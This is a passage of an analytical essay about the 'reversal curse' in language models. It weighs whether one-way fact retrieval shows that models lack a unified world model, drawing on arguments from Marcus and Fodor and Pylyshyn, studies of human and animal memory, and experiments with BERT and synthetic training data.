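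However, their test for whether a model has stored a fact is to have it continue the article's text, which also runs forwards. Passing the test shows that the model stored the fact, but not that it ever had a way to retrieve the fact in reverse. Models could have achieved their multiple-choice scores by looking up each of the four options forwards. Written reasoning, which recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't otherwise answer reliably, might also work by trying candidate answers this way.

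For facts on Wikipedia, a model may also have learned a separate association from B to A. If a text mentions A, then B, then A again, the second A follows B, so ordinary training can teach the model to produce A from B. Nwadike and colleagues demonstrated this effect of repetition in a small transformer. A correct answer to one of Calderon's reverse questions could therefore come from a search or from a B-to-A association learned in this way.

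## How does the argument against world models run, and which premises are disputed?

The argument from the reversal curse to the absence of a world model has three premises:

1. Whoever has a unified model of the world and learns that A is B can thereby say who B is.
2. Language models learn that A is B.
3. Language models cannot thereby say who B is.

It follows that language models have no unified model of the world. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The word "thereby" excludes a model that can name B only because it also trained on a sentence that states the fact in reverse order.

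The idea behind the argument is older than language models. When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed the paper by Berglund and colleagues, one reader recalled a child in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* who, after sleep-teaching, can recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but cannot say which river is the longest in Africa. Most readers of the novel conclude that the child has memorized a sentence without learning the fact.

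It would not help a defender of world models to say the same of a language model and deny that it ever learns that A is B, because a store of memorized sentences is even less like a world model than a store of one-way facts. The denial would also underrate the models, since GPT-3 answered forward questions in wordings it had not trained on.

The claim that models cannot name B holds up well for invented facts that appeared in one order, but it needs to be qualified for real facts. When Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models multiple-choice questions, nine did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, although they could have done so by looking up each option in the forward direction. A critic who relies on real facts has to say that models "cannot recall" B instead of "cannot say" it, and then explain why a unified world model would guarantee recall.

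Most of the dispute is about what a unified model would make possible.

### Marcus on rules, and a narrower claim about learning

Marcus gives the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 newsletter post, where he connects the curse with his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). The book argued that multilayer neural networks do not freely generalize universal relationships. He attributes this to their lack of explicit variables (placeholders, like the x and y of algebra, that can stand for any item) and of operations that apply to whatever a variable stands for. A rule such as "if x is married to y, then y is married to x" needs both. Without them, he argues, a network may do well on cases close to its training examples but will fail on cases beyond them.

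Marcus supposes that the training data contain billions of examples of symmetric relationships, so he finds the failure on a new pair all the more striking. He calls neural networks "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend on the exact question and on what happened to be in the training set. A system that knows Tom is Mary Lee's son but can't work out that Mary Lee is Tom's mother has, he writes, no business running the world's software. GPT-4 actually failed in going from mother to son, but his argument doesn't depend on the direction. He concludes that the field needs new ideas, perhaps neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The Language Log post also presents the curse as one of the clearest arguments for such systems.

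A commenter on LessWrong uses the curse to support a different claim, about how models learn. The commenter argues that a person who hears that A is B updates their picture of the world and sees at once that B is A, but a training step on the same sentence does not teach a network what the sentence says. The commenter compares training to a course in which professors lead students through the steps of a proof and then wipe the theorem from their memories. After enough repetitions, the students would be very good at the steps but still unable to use the theorem as something they know.

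This commenter accepts that language models eventually build something like a world model, and claims only that they do so slowly and by a poor method. That claim doesn't support the conclusion that they lack a world model. A language model's success with famous facts doesn't refute the claim, because the model may have needed many texts to learn them.

### Is reversal the same as systematicity?

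Marcus sees the curse as confirming a critique of neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988. They argued that human thought is systematic. According to *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), they meant that a person who can understand aRb, where R is a relation between a and b, can necessarily understand bRa. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

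Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* why systematicity was a problem for neural networks. A symbolic system represents a thought as a formula with parts, such as R(a, b). If it has the parts and the rule for combining them, it can also form R(b, a). A neural network could represent the thought that John loves Mary without representing John, Mary and loving separately, so nothing guarantees that it can also represent the thought that Mary loves John. It could be what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a punctate mind, one that understands one of these sentences but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that no such minds exist and that a theory of thought must explain why.

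Reversal is a different demand. In the notation of *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, it leads from aRb to bR⁻¹a.

| | Starts from | Requires | Same fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | understanding "John loves Mary" | understanding "Mary loves John" | no |
| Reversal | knowing that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer | naming Pfeiffer's son | yes |

A systematic thinker who understands "John loves Mary" only has to understand "Mary loves John" as well, whether or not it is true. In the Cruise example, systematicity requires GPT-4 to understand the false sentence "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother", and its failure to name her son gives no reason to think it can't. Systematicity and reversal are easy to confuse when the relation is symmetric, because the reverse of "Barack is married to Michelle" also has the form bRa. But reversal still depends on what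 someone can retrieve rather than what they can understand. Marcus describes the requirement as grasping both how a relates to b and how b relates to a, which could mean either systematicity or reversal.

A model could therefore be perfectly systematic and still suffer from the reversal curse. It could also avoid the curse without being systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a mind that stores a language of just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, as a list. The list is complete, but nothing about it explains why. Similarly, a network that learned every fact separately in both orders would pass all reversal tests without having any of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn were looking for.

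The two demands are more similar in the case of inference. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a symbolic system can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing one part of the formula with a variable. A question about a fact similarly leaves one part of the formula open. The formula mother-of(Pfeiffer, Cruise) can answer both mother-of(?, Cruise) and mother-of(Pfeiffer, ?).

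But a symbolic system must first find the formula. A French–English dictionary consists entirely of symbols in a fixed structure, yet it is sorted by French word, so a reader starting from an English word needs the English–French half. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that people can build symbolic systems that are not systematic, though only by complicating the rules. One-way retrieval doesn't require added complications, because a sorted list supports lookup in only one direction unless someone does extra work. Replacing networks with symbols would therefore not remove the curse by itself.

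Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was also about explanation. As Goodale and Mascarenhas stress, Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a neural network could behave systematically. They recommended treating networks as a theory of how the brain implements a symbolic system. A reversal failure is consistent with their view that a network's having one ability guarantees very little about whether it has related ones, but it is not the failure they described.
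Their challenge would also remain unanswered if a network could reverse every fact.

### What success in the context shows

Models easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so Berglund and colleagues infer that the curse does not come from a failure to understand logical deduction. In the comments on their LessWrong post, Owain Evans, who led the project, distinguishes in-context reasoning, where all the premises are in the prompt, from out-of-context reasoning, where the model must use premises it learned in training. He thinks models can resemble people in the first kind of reasoning without resembling them in the second.

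If a model can answer "Daphne Barrington" when its prompt contains both the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and the question of who directed it, the model already has whatever knowledge of the relation the task requires. This is a serious problem for the claim that the curse shows models don't know what "mother" means or that identity holds both ways.

Evans sent Marcus examples of GPT-4 succeeding in this way, and Marcus describes them as matching a template. He is troubled that the model seems to grasp an abstraction in one setting but can't carry it over to another.

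In the simplest tests, where a prompt contains one fact and asks for a name, a model could succeed by copying the only other name in the prompt, without knowing anything about the relation. Copying explains success less well when the prompt contains many facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) put a whole reversal training set into Gemini's context. The model had to connect the description with the right name among many, although it might have done so by finding the matching words and copying the name beside them.

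It is also odd for Marcus to contrast template matching with abstraction, because a template with slots for names that works on names that are new to the model is close to the operation over variables that he says networks lack. If models have such a template, a better explanation for their failure on stored facts is that they can't apply it to a fact that the query doesn't retrieve from memory.

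This does not answer his complaint about carrying an abstraction from one setting to another. A person who knew both the rule and the fact would normally combine them, and a model often does not. But that complaint is about retrieval, so it no longer supports the claim that models have learned no general rules.

### When "is" cannot be turned round

Other critics dispute whether someone who learns that A is B should be able to say who B is. A reader in the Language Log discussion defended the models' behavior as proper caution, because "Socrates is a man" only places Socrates in a group. The commenter Dweomite raised the same objection on LessWrong.

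The usual answer is that the experiments used descriptions with "the", as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'". The word normally implies that exactly one person fits, but it doesn't guarantee it. Another Language Log reader noticed that Olaf Scholz, whom Berglund and colleagues call the ninth Chancellor of Germany, is the ninth only if the count begins with the Federal Republic in 1949. If it begins in 1871, the ninth is Friedrich Ebert. By one common numbering, the same Weimar Republic politician was both the 12th chancellor and the 20th.

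Evans answers the objection from ambiguity by pointing to the probabilities. A model that was unsure whether an "is" could be reversed should still have made the right name somewhat more likely. Suppose that it gave only a one-in-ten chance to the reading on which Hawthorne and the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" are the same person, and otherwise guessed among 30 names. The probability of "Hawthorne" given the description would be

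0.1 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.13,

while every other name would have a probability of 0.03. A difference that large would have been easy to detect, but Berglund and colleagues found no increase at all. Evans adds that translation shows the same effect. "A is translated as B" is not strictly reversible, yet anyone would expect it to make "B is translated as A" more likely.

So caution about "is" can't explain the curse. Dweomite's more careful version of the objection is harder to answer. He agrees that a good enough model should reverse the facts in the experiment, but doubts that people do it by applying a general rule to "A is B". If someone says "mighty is the king of the elves" and then asks who the king of the elves is, the answer isn't "mighty". Dweomite suspects people instead know thousands of narrower patterns, such as a person's name followed by a creator's title and the thing created. He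 predicts that a model could learn to reverse facts only by learning a lot of similarly specific information.

If he is right, the argument's opening premise has to be limited to cases where the learner recognizes that the description fits only one person and knows how to reverse that particular relation. The restriction is modest, and the examples with invented celebrities probably meet it, but it means that a general appeal to the logic of identity isn't enough to support the premise.

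### Do people reverse what they learn?

The argument also assumes that people, who presumably have a model of the world, can reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues write that a person who learns that Scholz was the ninth chancellor can also answer who the ninth chancellor was. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) calls the ability "an elementary function of human intelligence" and says that a child can learn such general rules from a few observations of both directions.

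Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), who described facts about celebrities as indexed under the celebrity, predicted on LessWrong that people would show the same asymmetry on the Cruise questions. Caspar Oesterheld predicted the opposite. He expected more people to be able to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son than to name Cruise's mother, because many would recognize her name but couldn't recall it. He also thought more people could say who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born, even though they more often read the fact with Einstein first. He suggested that a fair test would need two items equally easy to recall.

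Psychologists have run roughly this kind of test for decades. They show people pairs of unrelated words, then give them one word from each pair and ask for the other. Kahana reviews the results in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002). In a long series of experiments by Bennet Murdock in the 1960s, people recalled the first word from the second almost exactly as well as the second from the first. This held wherever the pair appeared in the list, after different delays, and whether people had seen the pair one, two or three times.

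Two separate links could also produce equal averages if they were equally strong on average. Kahana therefore tested each pair in both directions. If the links were independent, success in one direction would not predict success in the other. He found a correlation close to 1 between the two directions, about as high as when he tested a pair twice in the same direction. He takes this as evidence that people store a pair as a single whole.

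The mathematics in his paper gives a reason to be careful here. In one simple model of memory, each word is a vector and studying a pair (a, b) adds the matrix b aᵀ to a memory matrix W. If all the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, then

W a = b, but W b = 0,

so the memory can go from a to b but not back. This is the reversal curse in miniature, in a model that psychologists were using long before GPT-3. To allow backward recall, the memory has to add a second matrix, so that each pair contributes

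γ₁ b aᵀ + γ₂ a bᵀ,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the strengths of the two links. If the two strengths are always equal for any given pair, this memory behaves as though each pair had a single two-way link. Kahana's correlation thus shows that people form both directions together, but it can't rule out two records that they always write at the same time.

People do recall some things mainly in one direction. After recalling a word from a list, they are about twice as likely to go on to the following word as to the one before it. Most people find the alphabet hard to say backwards. Kahana describes an experiment by Nancy Waugh in which people got faster with practice at answering in the forward direction, then slowed almost to their original speed when she switched the direction. Research by Popov and colleagues, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Why we don’t serve “cheese and macaroni”*, suggests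 that people keep separate forward and backward links between words related in meaning, and can strengthen one more than the other.

Evans suspects that people also learn in one direction, but that rehearsal masks this. Someone learning Spanish who repeats "casa, house, casa, house", for example, rehearses both orders. An experiment in Kahana's review is consistent with his suggestion. Wollen, Fox and Lowry showed people one pair per second and had them read the words aloud, which left little chance for silent rehearsal. Partway through learning, those tested forwards remembered more than those tested backwards.

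But the difference was one of degree, as it usually is in people. In *Spacing, Feedback, and Testing Boost Vocabulary Learning in a Web Application*, learners studied each word pair in one direction and took tests in both. They recalled 66.2% of the pairs they had studied from the first language to the second, and 59.9% of those they had studied the other way. If they could recall words only in the direction they had studied, and took equally many tests each way, neither figure could exceed 50%. A commenter on LessWrong who had memorized the Greek letters estimated their own rate of transfer to the untrained direction at about 20%, which is poor but higher than GPT-3's score of close to zero.

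### Evidence from monkeys and pigeons

Laboratory studies may have overstated how well people reverse associations. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) reports that a review by Chartier and Fagot found flaws that could have this effect in nearly all of 37 human studies. Many of the studies showed both items on the screen together, which may have taught both directions, or gave instructions that suggested pairs worked both ways.

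Navarro and Wasserman designed a test in which learning the pairs backward would lead to mistakes. Participants saw one picture and had to choose its partner from two others. After object 5, for instance, the correct choice was pattern 5. But after pattern 5 the correct choice was object 8, and object 5 sometimes appeared as the wrong option. Anyone who had also learned the link from pattern 5 back to object 5 would be tempted to choose object 5. In one experiment, a group of 20 people trained only on pairs arranged this way. In another, 20 more did the same with a one-second gap between the first picture and the choices. The researchers found robust evidence in both experiments that people had formed the backward links. Pigeons in their earlier study showed no sign of forming such links.

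van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, compared people with macaque monkeys. Over three days, 31 people and two monkeys saw objects paired with speech sounds, always in the same order for a given pair. The researchers then recorded brain activity while occasionally presenting mismatched pairs. Human brains showed a surprise response to a mismatch in either order, with no significant difference between the two. The monkeys' brains responded only to mismatches in the order they had learned.

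Two monkeys is a small sample, but the result fits older evidence. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 baboons learned to match pairs of shapes with more than 80% accuracy. When the experimenters reversed the order of the shapes, accuracy fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

These animals pose a problem for the argument. Marcus expects even creatures without language to grasp how two things are related whichever of them comes first. He may be right if that means systematicity, but if it means reversing a learned pairing, baboons mostly can't, and few people would conclude that a baboon has no model of its surroundings. A critic could reply that baboons have a world model that isn't unified. That would make the premise a definition of "unified" rather than a claim based on what is known about creatures with world models, and the argument would show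 only that language models lack the ability to retrieve facts in both directions.

The comparison with people is also imperfect, because someone who has just heard a sentence still has it in mind, much as a model has its prompt. In the LessWrong discussion about learning, another commenter noted that he could easily say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer was while reading the thread but expected not to remember a month later. Murdock's short lists, which people studied and recalled within one session, may therefore resemble a model's context more than its weights. The three days of exposure in the brain-imaging study are more like training.

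Marcus rejects the comparison with people. He wouldn't want a calculator to be slower and less accurate at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100.000 × 13 just because people are, and he thinks computers should make optimal use of the information they receive. That is a reasonable standard for engineers, but it doesn't help the argument about world models, which depends on a world model making reversal possible. If people have world models and sometimes fail to reverse facts, then a failure doesn't show that a world model is missing, even if a computer ought to do better. Marcus would do better to rely on the evidence that people reverse arbitrary pairings spontaneously, even when doing so loses them points.

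### A flaw with little practical cost

In a comment on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues, the pseudonymous writer gwern accepted for the sake of argument that people reverse facts and models don't, and asked why anyone should care. His objection, which he calls the "Approximator's Counter", is that when a system falls short of an ideal but its performance hardly suffers, the shortfall "may simply disprove the value of that idealized standard". He cites Wittgenstein's remark that if someone found a contradiction in arithmetic, it would only prove that an arithmetic with a contradiction in it could serve very well.

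The critics reason that a good model of the world reverses facts, that language models don't, and that they are therefore deficient. Gwern observes that language models work well and concludes that reversal must matter less than people thought. If logic were so valuable, he argues, people would be using symbolic systems such as Cyc, a long-running project to write down common knowledge as logical rules.

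One of the researchers agreed that two-way relations might not be worth learning if they are hard for networks to store, but thought this would be an interesting discovery in itself. Evans was less concerned with reversal than with what models infer more broadly from their training data, since some of these inferences could surprise their developers.

How far gwern's objection succeeds depends on how much the curse impairs recall. The impairment is modest for widely discussed facts and close to total for facts that appear in only one order. A user who asks mostly about famous people may never notice the curse, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, each written in one order, could run into it constantly.

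Even where the reversal curse does little harm, gwern's objection does not refute any of the three premises. Language models may still have no unified model of the world, and he disputes only whether this is a defect. Someone who wants to know how models represent facts can accept his point and still find the argument against world models convincing.

### Can one failure refute a claim that comes in degrees?

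Marcus compares the reversal curse to a counterexample in mathematics. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 support the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 disproves it. He complains that people who discuss neural networks are too impressed by the successes and pay too little attention to the failures.

The comparison works for claims about every case. "Odd numbers below ten are mostly prime" would survive the discovery that 9 is not, and many claims about world models are more like this. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy each of them:

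- their internal states carry information about the world;
- those states help to cause the model's behavior;
- reasoning with them follows familiar patterns;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
- they emerged from a process of selection, which for a language model is training.

The model's failure to name Pfeiffer's son bears mainly on the condition about reasoning, since anyone who believed that Pfeiffer was Cruise's mother would ordinarily infer that Cruise was her son. It does not bear on the role of selection. The model's other states may still carry information, and the state it enters when it processes "Tom Cruise" may still carry information about his mother.

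Unity itself can be a matter of degree. Let u be the share of its stored facts that a model can retrieve from either entity. The Cruise example by itself lowers u by a negligible amount. But suppose that a share q of the facts appeared in training in only one order, and that the model can reverse none of these. Then

u ≤ 1 − q,

and how unified the model can be depends largely on q. Outsiders can't measure q for commercial models, but it is probably much lower for facts about celebrities than for obscure ones.

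Marcus's comparison understates his case. The number 9 refutes the conjecture about primes, but it doesn't show which other odd numbers are counterexamples. The experiments with invented people show that models almost always fail to reverse a whole class of facts. That is enough to refute the general claim that when a language model learns a fact from a sentence, it can retrieve the fact from either of the entities the sentence names.

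## Do models learn which relations can be reversed?

English grammar does not mark which relations can be reversed. Readers need to know that "Alice is married to Bob" implies that Bob is married to Alice, whereas "Alice admires Bob" leaves open whether Bob admires Alice. This suggests a reply to the argument against world models. A model has to learn from examples whether each relation can be reversed, so a model that fails to reverse a fact may just lack the rule for that relation. In that case, enough examples should fix the failure.

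Experiments with made-up facts support the first half of this reply. Models can learn something like a relation rule from examples and apply it to people who never appeared in their training text. But learning the rule does not enable them to recall a fact in the direction missing from that text.

### A model that reversed almost everything

In 2020, three years before the reversal curse was named, Kassner and colleagues studied rule learning by training Google's 2018 model BERT from scratch on short facts about 5,000 made-up entities and 500 made-up relations. Half of the relations were symmetric, so the training text usually contained both (e, r, f) and (f, r, e). The other half linked entities at random. The researchers left out a tenth of the reversed facts, then had BERT fill in the blank in "f r ___". The prompt did not include the original fact, so BERT had to rely on its weights.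 Its precision was 98.4%, and 87.2% in a similar experiment with pairs of inverse relations.

GPT-3 could not do this, but the two models learn differently. BERT is trained to predict randomly hidden words from the words on both sides. A fact such as "e r f" therefore gives it practice at producing e from f as well as f from e, so it never has to retrieve a fact in the reverse of the order it was trained on.

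BERT had also learned less about the relations than these scores suggest. When Kassner and colleagues reversed facts that used the random relations, BERT treated the relations as symmetric in close to 100% of cases. This is like learning that Alice admires Bob and concluding that Bob admires Alice. The researchers thought this test was unfair, because nothing in the training text had shown a relation failing to reverse. They added relations whose facts formed chains, (e, r, f) and (f, r, g), so that f was paired with g and not with e. BERT memorized these facts, but in the test it treated only 14.85% of such cases as non-symmetric. When they added similar counterevidence for inverse relations, precision fell from 87.2% to 17%.

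So BERT reversed nearly everything and GPT-3 reversed nothing, and neither result shows that the model learned which relations can be reversed. A test with only valid reverse queries would have given BERT an almost perfect score, because it would not check whether the model also reverses relations that can't be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* calls this mistake "over-reversal".

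Kassner and colleagues suspect that people, by contrast, assume a relation is not symmetric until they have evidence that it is, because most English verbs are not symmetric. This is compatible with the evidence that people form backward links spontaneously. Someone who knows that Alice admires Bob can recall this on hearing Bob's name without believing that Bob admires Alice.

### Artificial families

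Yihua Zhu and colleagues, in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, ran a more detailed study on models that predict the next token. They generated thousands of small knowledge graphs, each with three invented people. One pair had an inverse relation (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), another pair had a symmetric one (friend, brother or spouse), and each person had a job.

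In the training graphs, every relation between two people appeared both ways. In 500 test graphs, each relation appeared only one way, so the text might state that A is the father of B but not that B is the son of A. The researchers used a few templates to turn all the graphs into sentences, then shuffled the sentences into paragraphs. They trained networks on these paragraphs. The networks were modeled on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and most had 12 layers. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to answer questions, using only the training graphs. A fifth of the fine-tuning data was enough for good results.

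There were three types of question:

- **Memory questions** ask for a fact that the text about the test graphs stated, such as A's job.
- **Inference questions** ask for the counterpart that the text left out. After training on "A is the father of B", the question is "Who is the son of A?"
- **Context questions** concern people who appear nowhere in the training text. The prompt states one relation, and the model has to supply its counterpart, either by completing a sentence ("A is the father of B. B is the son of …") or by answering a question.

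The context questions best test whether a model has learned something that applies beyond the people it trained on. With 2,000 training graphs, accuracy on them was close to zero. With 5,000, the models completed 18% of the sentences correctly for inverse relations and 34% for symmetric ones, and with 10,000 they completed more than 95% of both. When the test used questions instead of sentences to complete, accuracy began to climb only after 20,000 graphs and reached about 85%, with no clear sign of levelling off.

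Varied wording also mattered. With 10,000 graphs, accuracy on inverse relations rose from 13.5% to over 95% as the number of differently worded paragraphs per graph increased from one to ten. But with only 2,000 graphs, accuracy was zero even with 100 paragraphs per graph, so varied wording could not make up for having too few graphs.

Even networks with two or three layers could complete about 85% of the sentences, although a one-layer network completed only around 10%. This fits Hanlin Zhu's proof that a simplified one-layer network cannot represent a rule about relations. The networks needed more data to learn that if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is C's grandfather, which requires combining two facts. Accuracy on this rule was near zero with 50,000 graphs and 47.6% with 100,000.

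Zhu and colleagues also looked at how highly each layer of a 12-layer network ranked the first part of the correct name. In networks trained on 10,000 graphs or more, its rank began to improve around layer 5 and was close to first by the last layer. In the network trained on 2,000 graphs, its average rank was worse than 125th until layer 8, then improved, but worsened again in the last two layers. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that successful networks work out the relation in their middle layers, but they observed the ranks without intervening on them.

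### Rules and stored facts come apart

Accuracy on the inference questions fell instead, from above 95% with 2,000 training graphs to below 5% with 200,000. Zhu and colleagues think the models ran out of capacity, because a network of fixed size had to store more and more names. Adding layers restored much of the accuracy, which supports this explanation.

A model can therefore learn how fathers and sons are related and still be unable to name a particular man's son, because it has not stored that fact. The order in which the abilities appeared supports this. In a network trained on 20,000 graphs, sentence completion jumped to nearly perfect at around the twentieth pass through the data, before the answers about stored people improved. This reverses the usual pattern in "grokking", where a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes much later.

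The models trained on 2,000 graphs are harder to interpret, because they answered nearly all the inference questions but failed on new people. They may have answered without learning a rule. In the test graphs, each person comes first in at most one sentence that mentions another person, so a model could ignore the word "son" and name whoever followed A in training. Zhu and colleagues likewise suspect that models trained on too few examples rely on words that occur together or on weak memorization.

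The context questions have a similar weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. When a prompt names two people and ends in "B is the son of", a model can answer by copying the only other name. *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (2023) tries to block this kind of shortcut by reversing the usual definition of a relation, so a model that relies on the familiar direction gives the wrong answer.

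The artificial families also had no relation like "admires". Every relation between two people had a counterpart, so a model that reversed everything, as BERT did, would have done just as well. A useful check would have been to ask for A's wife after stating only that A is B's father. The jump in accuracy shows that models can learn a pattern from examples and apply it to new people, but it doesn't show that they learn which relations can be reversed.

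### Rules in models trained on ordinary text

Zhu and colleagues repeated the sentence-completion test on the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web pages. They continued its training on different numbers of artificial families.

| Additional training graphs | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 20.2% | 23.4% |
| 20,000 | 35.3% | 37.3% |
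| 30,000 | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| 50,000 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

Accuracy again rose sharply, but it is unclear how suddenly, because there were no measurements between 30,000 and 50,000 graphs. The low starting accuracy may reflect GPT-2's small size and stilted phrases in the templates, such as "acts in the role of wife to", so it doesn't show that web text teaches nothing about fathers and sons. Even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt.

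When a model is trained on natural text, it is difficult to tell whether it has learned a rule or memorized each direction separately. Kassner and colleagues tested large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model, on real relations. For countries that share a border, 152 answers were consistent with symmetry and 2 were not. For capitals, 59 were consistent and 1 was not. But a Google search found 54,800 pages with "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 with "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta", so the models could have learned both versions directly. For the relative sizes of countries, which people write about less often, only 54 answers were consistent and 99 were not. One of the models gave both the answer that Brazil is smaller than Russia and the answer that Russia is smaller than Brazil.

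In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) tested more directly whether a model can tell reversible relations from irreversible ones. They gave RoBERTa statements paired with their reversals, and it had to classify the second as following from the first, as with "borders", or contradicting it, as with "is part of". RoBERTa scored 48.3%, where guessing would give 50%. After retraining on between 48 and 400 examples, depending on the method, it scored 100%, even when code numbers replaced the names. The dataset has only 14 relations, so the model may have learned little more than a label for each, though it needed very few examples to do so.

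Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) report poor results for newer models in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, but the results are difficult to trust. They gave five small open models 5,457 sentences and asked which relation held from one person or thing to another. One sentence mentions "Niels Bohr and his son Aage", and the benchmark's correct answer for the relation from Aage to Niels is "child". But the description supplied with some of the questions defines "child" as a relation in which the subject *has* the other person as a child, which would make Niels the son of Aage. A model that followed the description would be marked wrong. On one set of questions without descriptions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9%, much worse than guessing. It may have interpreted the labels in the opposite sense from the benchmark.

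### Why the rule does not supply the missing direction

The inference question "Who is the son of A?" replaces "father" in "A is the father of B" with "son", but it still gives A and asks for B, the same order as in training. It therefore tests whether the model can connect the two words, not whether it can recall the fact in reverse. A model could answer correctly and still be unable to say who B's father is.

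Earlier work often changed the order and the relation word together. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) trained models on facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested them on 1,050 facts whose inverses were not in the training data. The models got better at recalling the facts as given, but only slightly better at answering the inverse questions. The paper suggests that language models handle inverse relations poorly. However, each inverse question also reversed the order, giving B and asking for A, so trouble with the order alone would have produced the same result.

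Zhu and colleagues varied the query's order and its relation word separately. When a query followed the training order, models did about as well with the inverse word as with the original. When it reversed that order, accuracy was far lower with either word. Symmetric relations, such as friendship, showed the same gap, even though they have no inverse word to learn. If models failed because they had not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father", they should have reversed friendships more accurately than fatherhood, and they did not.

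The wording of the questions cannot explain the gap either. For facts stated in the text, such as "A is the husband of B," the question "Who is the husband of B?" reversed the training order, while "A is the husband of who?" followed it. For the counterparts missing from the text, such as "B is the wife of A," the question "Who is the wife of A?" followed the training order, while "B is the wife of who?" reversed it. Models did better on the questions that followed the training order in both cases.

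The training data for these models also included thousands of families in which every relation appeared in both directions, far more than the few facts that Berglund and colleagues included in both orders. A shortage of examples is therefore a much less convincing explanation here.

Models still answered up to about half of the memory questions that gave B and asked for A. The format of the data may explain this, because each paragraph mentions the same three people several times in shuffled sentences, so B's name often comes before A's somewhere in the text. A model that had learned only which three people belong together could also score 50% by guessing between the other two.

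In another of their results, models did worse on reverse queries even when the prompt stated the fact, so the way training stores facts cannot be the whole explanation. Yet models with enough training almost perfectly completed "A is the father of B. B is the son of …", which also requires going from B back to A. They may have done better here because the training paragraphs contained many such pairs of sentences.

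In the first of two further experiments on the cause, Zhu and colleagues tested the job facts, which the templates had presented in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's occupation is chef"). The gap between forward and reverse queries almost disappeared, and they conclude that training in both orders largely removes the problem. But their example queries both give the person and ask for the job: "What is the job of Gregory Joel Henderson?" counts as reverse and "Gregory Joel Henderson's job is what?" as forward. A true reverse query would give the job and ask for the person, which would make little sense here because people share the 300 jobs. Even if these queries did test reversal, the result would show only that a model can learn a direction it has trained on, not that it can work out a missing one.

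The second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. On questions about the relations between people, its reverse scores averaged only about four percentage points higher than its forward scores. The researchers had to rearrange the training text for this model and describe its training as not yet fully mature, so they conclude only that the gap is small. A small gap is still what one would expect if left-to-right training caused the reversal curse.

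Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from this bias towards the training order, not from the models not knowing what the relations mean. The possible shortcuts in their tests only slightly weaken this conclusion. Even if their models ignored the relation words, the difference between forward and reverse queries would still need an explanation, and the order of the names would be the obvious one.

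A simple calculation shows why more examples of a rule might not help. If a model must first find the fact and then apply the rule to it,

P(correct answer) = P(finds the fact) × P(applies the rule, given the fact).

If a model has a 1% chance of finding the fact and a 90% chance of applying the rule, it is right 0.9% of the time. Perfecting the rule raises this to only 1%. Networks need not work in two separate steps like this, but the reply that models merely lack the rule works only if applying the rule is the less likely step, and in these experiments finding the fact was less likely.

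The evidence comes from small models and text made from templates, and the researchers mostly trained each model only once because of the cost. They also did not give GPT-2 any reverse queries, so they can't say whether the bias towards the training order explains failures in models that learned from ordinary text. The best sign that it does comes from much larger models, including GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could match invented names with descriptions when the facts were in their context, but not when they had only learned them in training.

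## Does varied training data let a model reverse a fact it saw in only one order?

We can't tell from Yihua Zhu's artificial families what more data would achieve, because their shuffled paragraphs often put the same two names in both orders. A cleaner test is to train a model by ordinary next-token prediction on many facts in both orders and on some facts in only one. If models fail to reverse facts only because they have seen too few examples of reversal, they should learn from the facts shown in both orders to reverse the others.

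Berglund's group included 30 facts stated in both orders in each training run, and Hanlin Zhu's group included 140. Neither group saw any reversal of the facts stated in only one order. Later experiments included thousands of facts stated in both orders, and their results conflict.

### Entities without names

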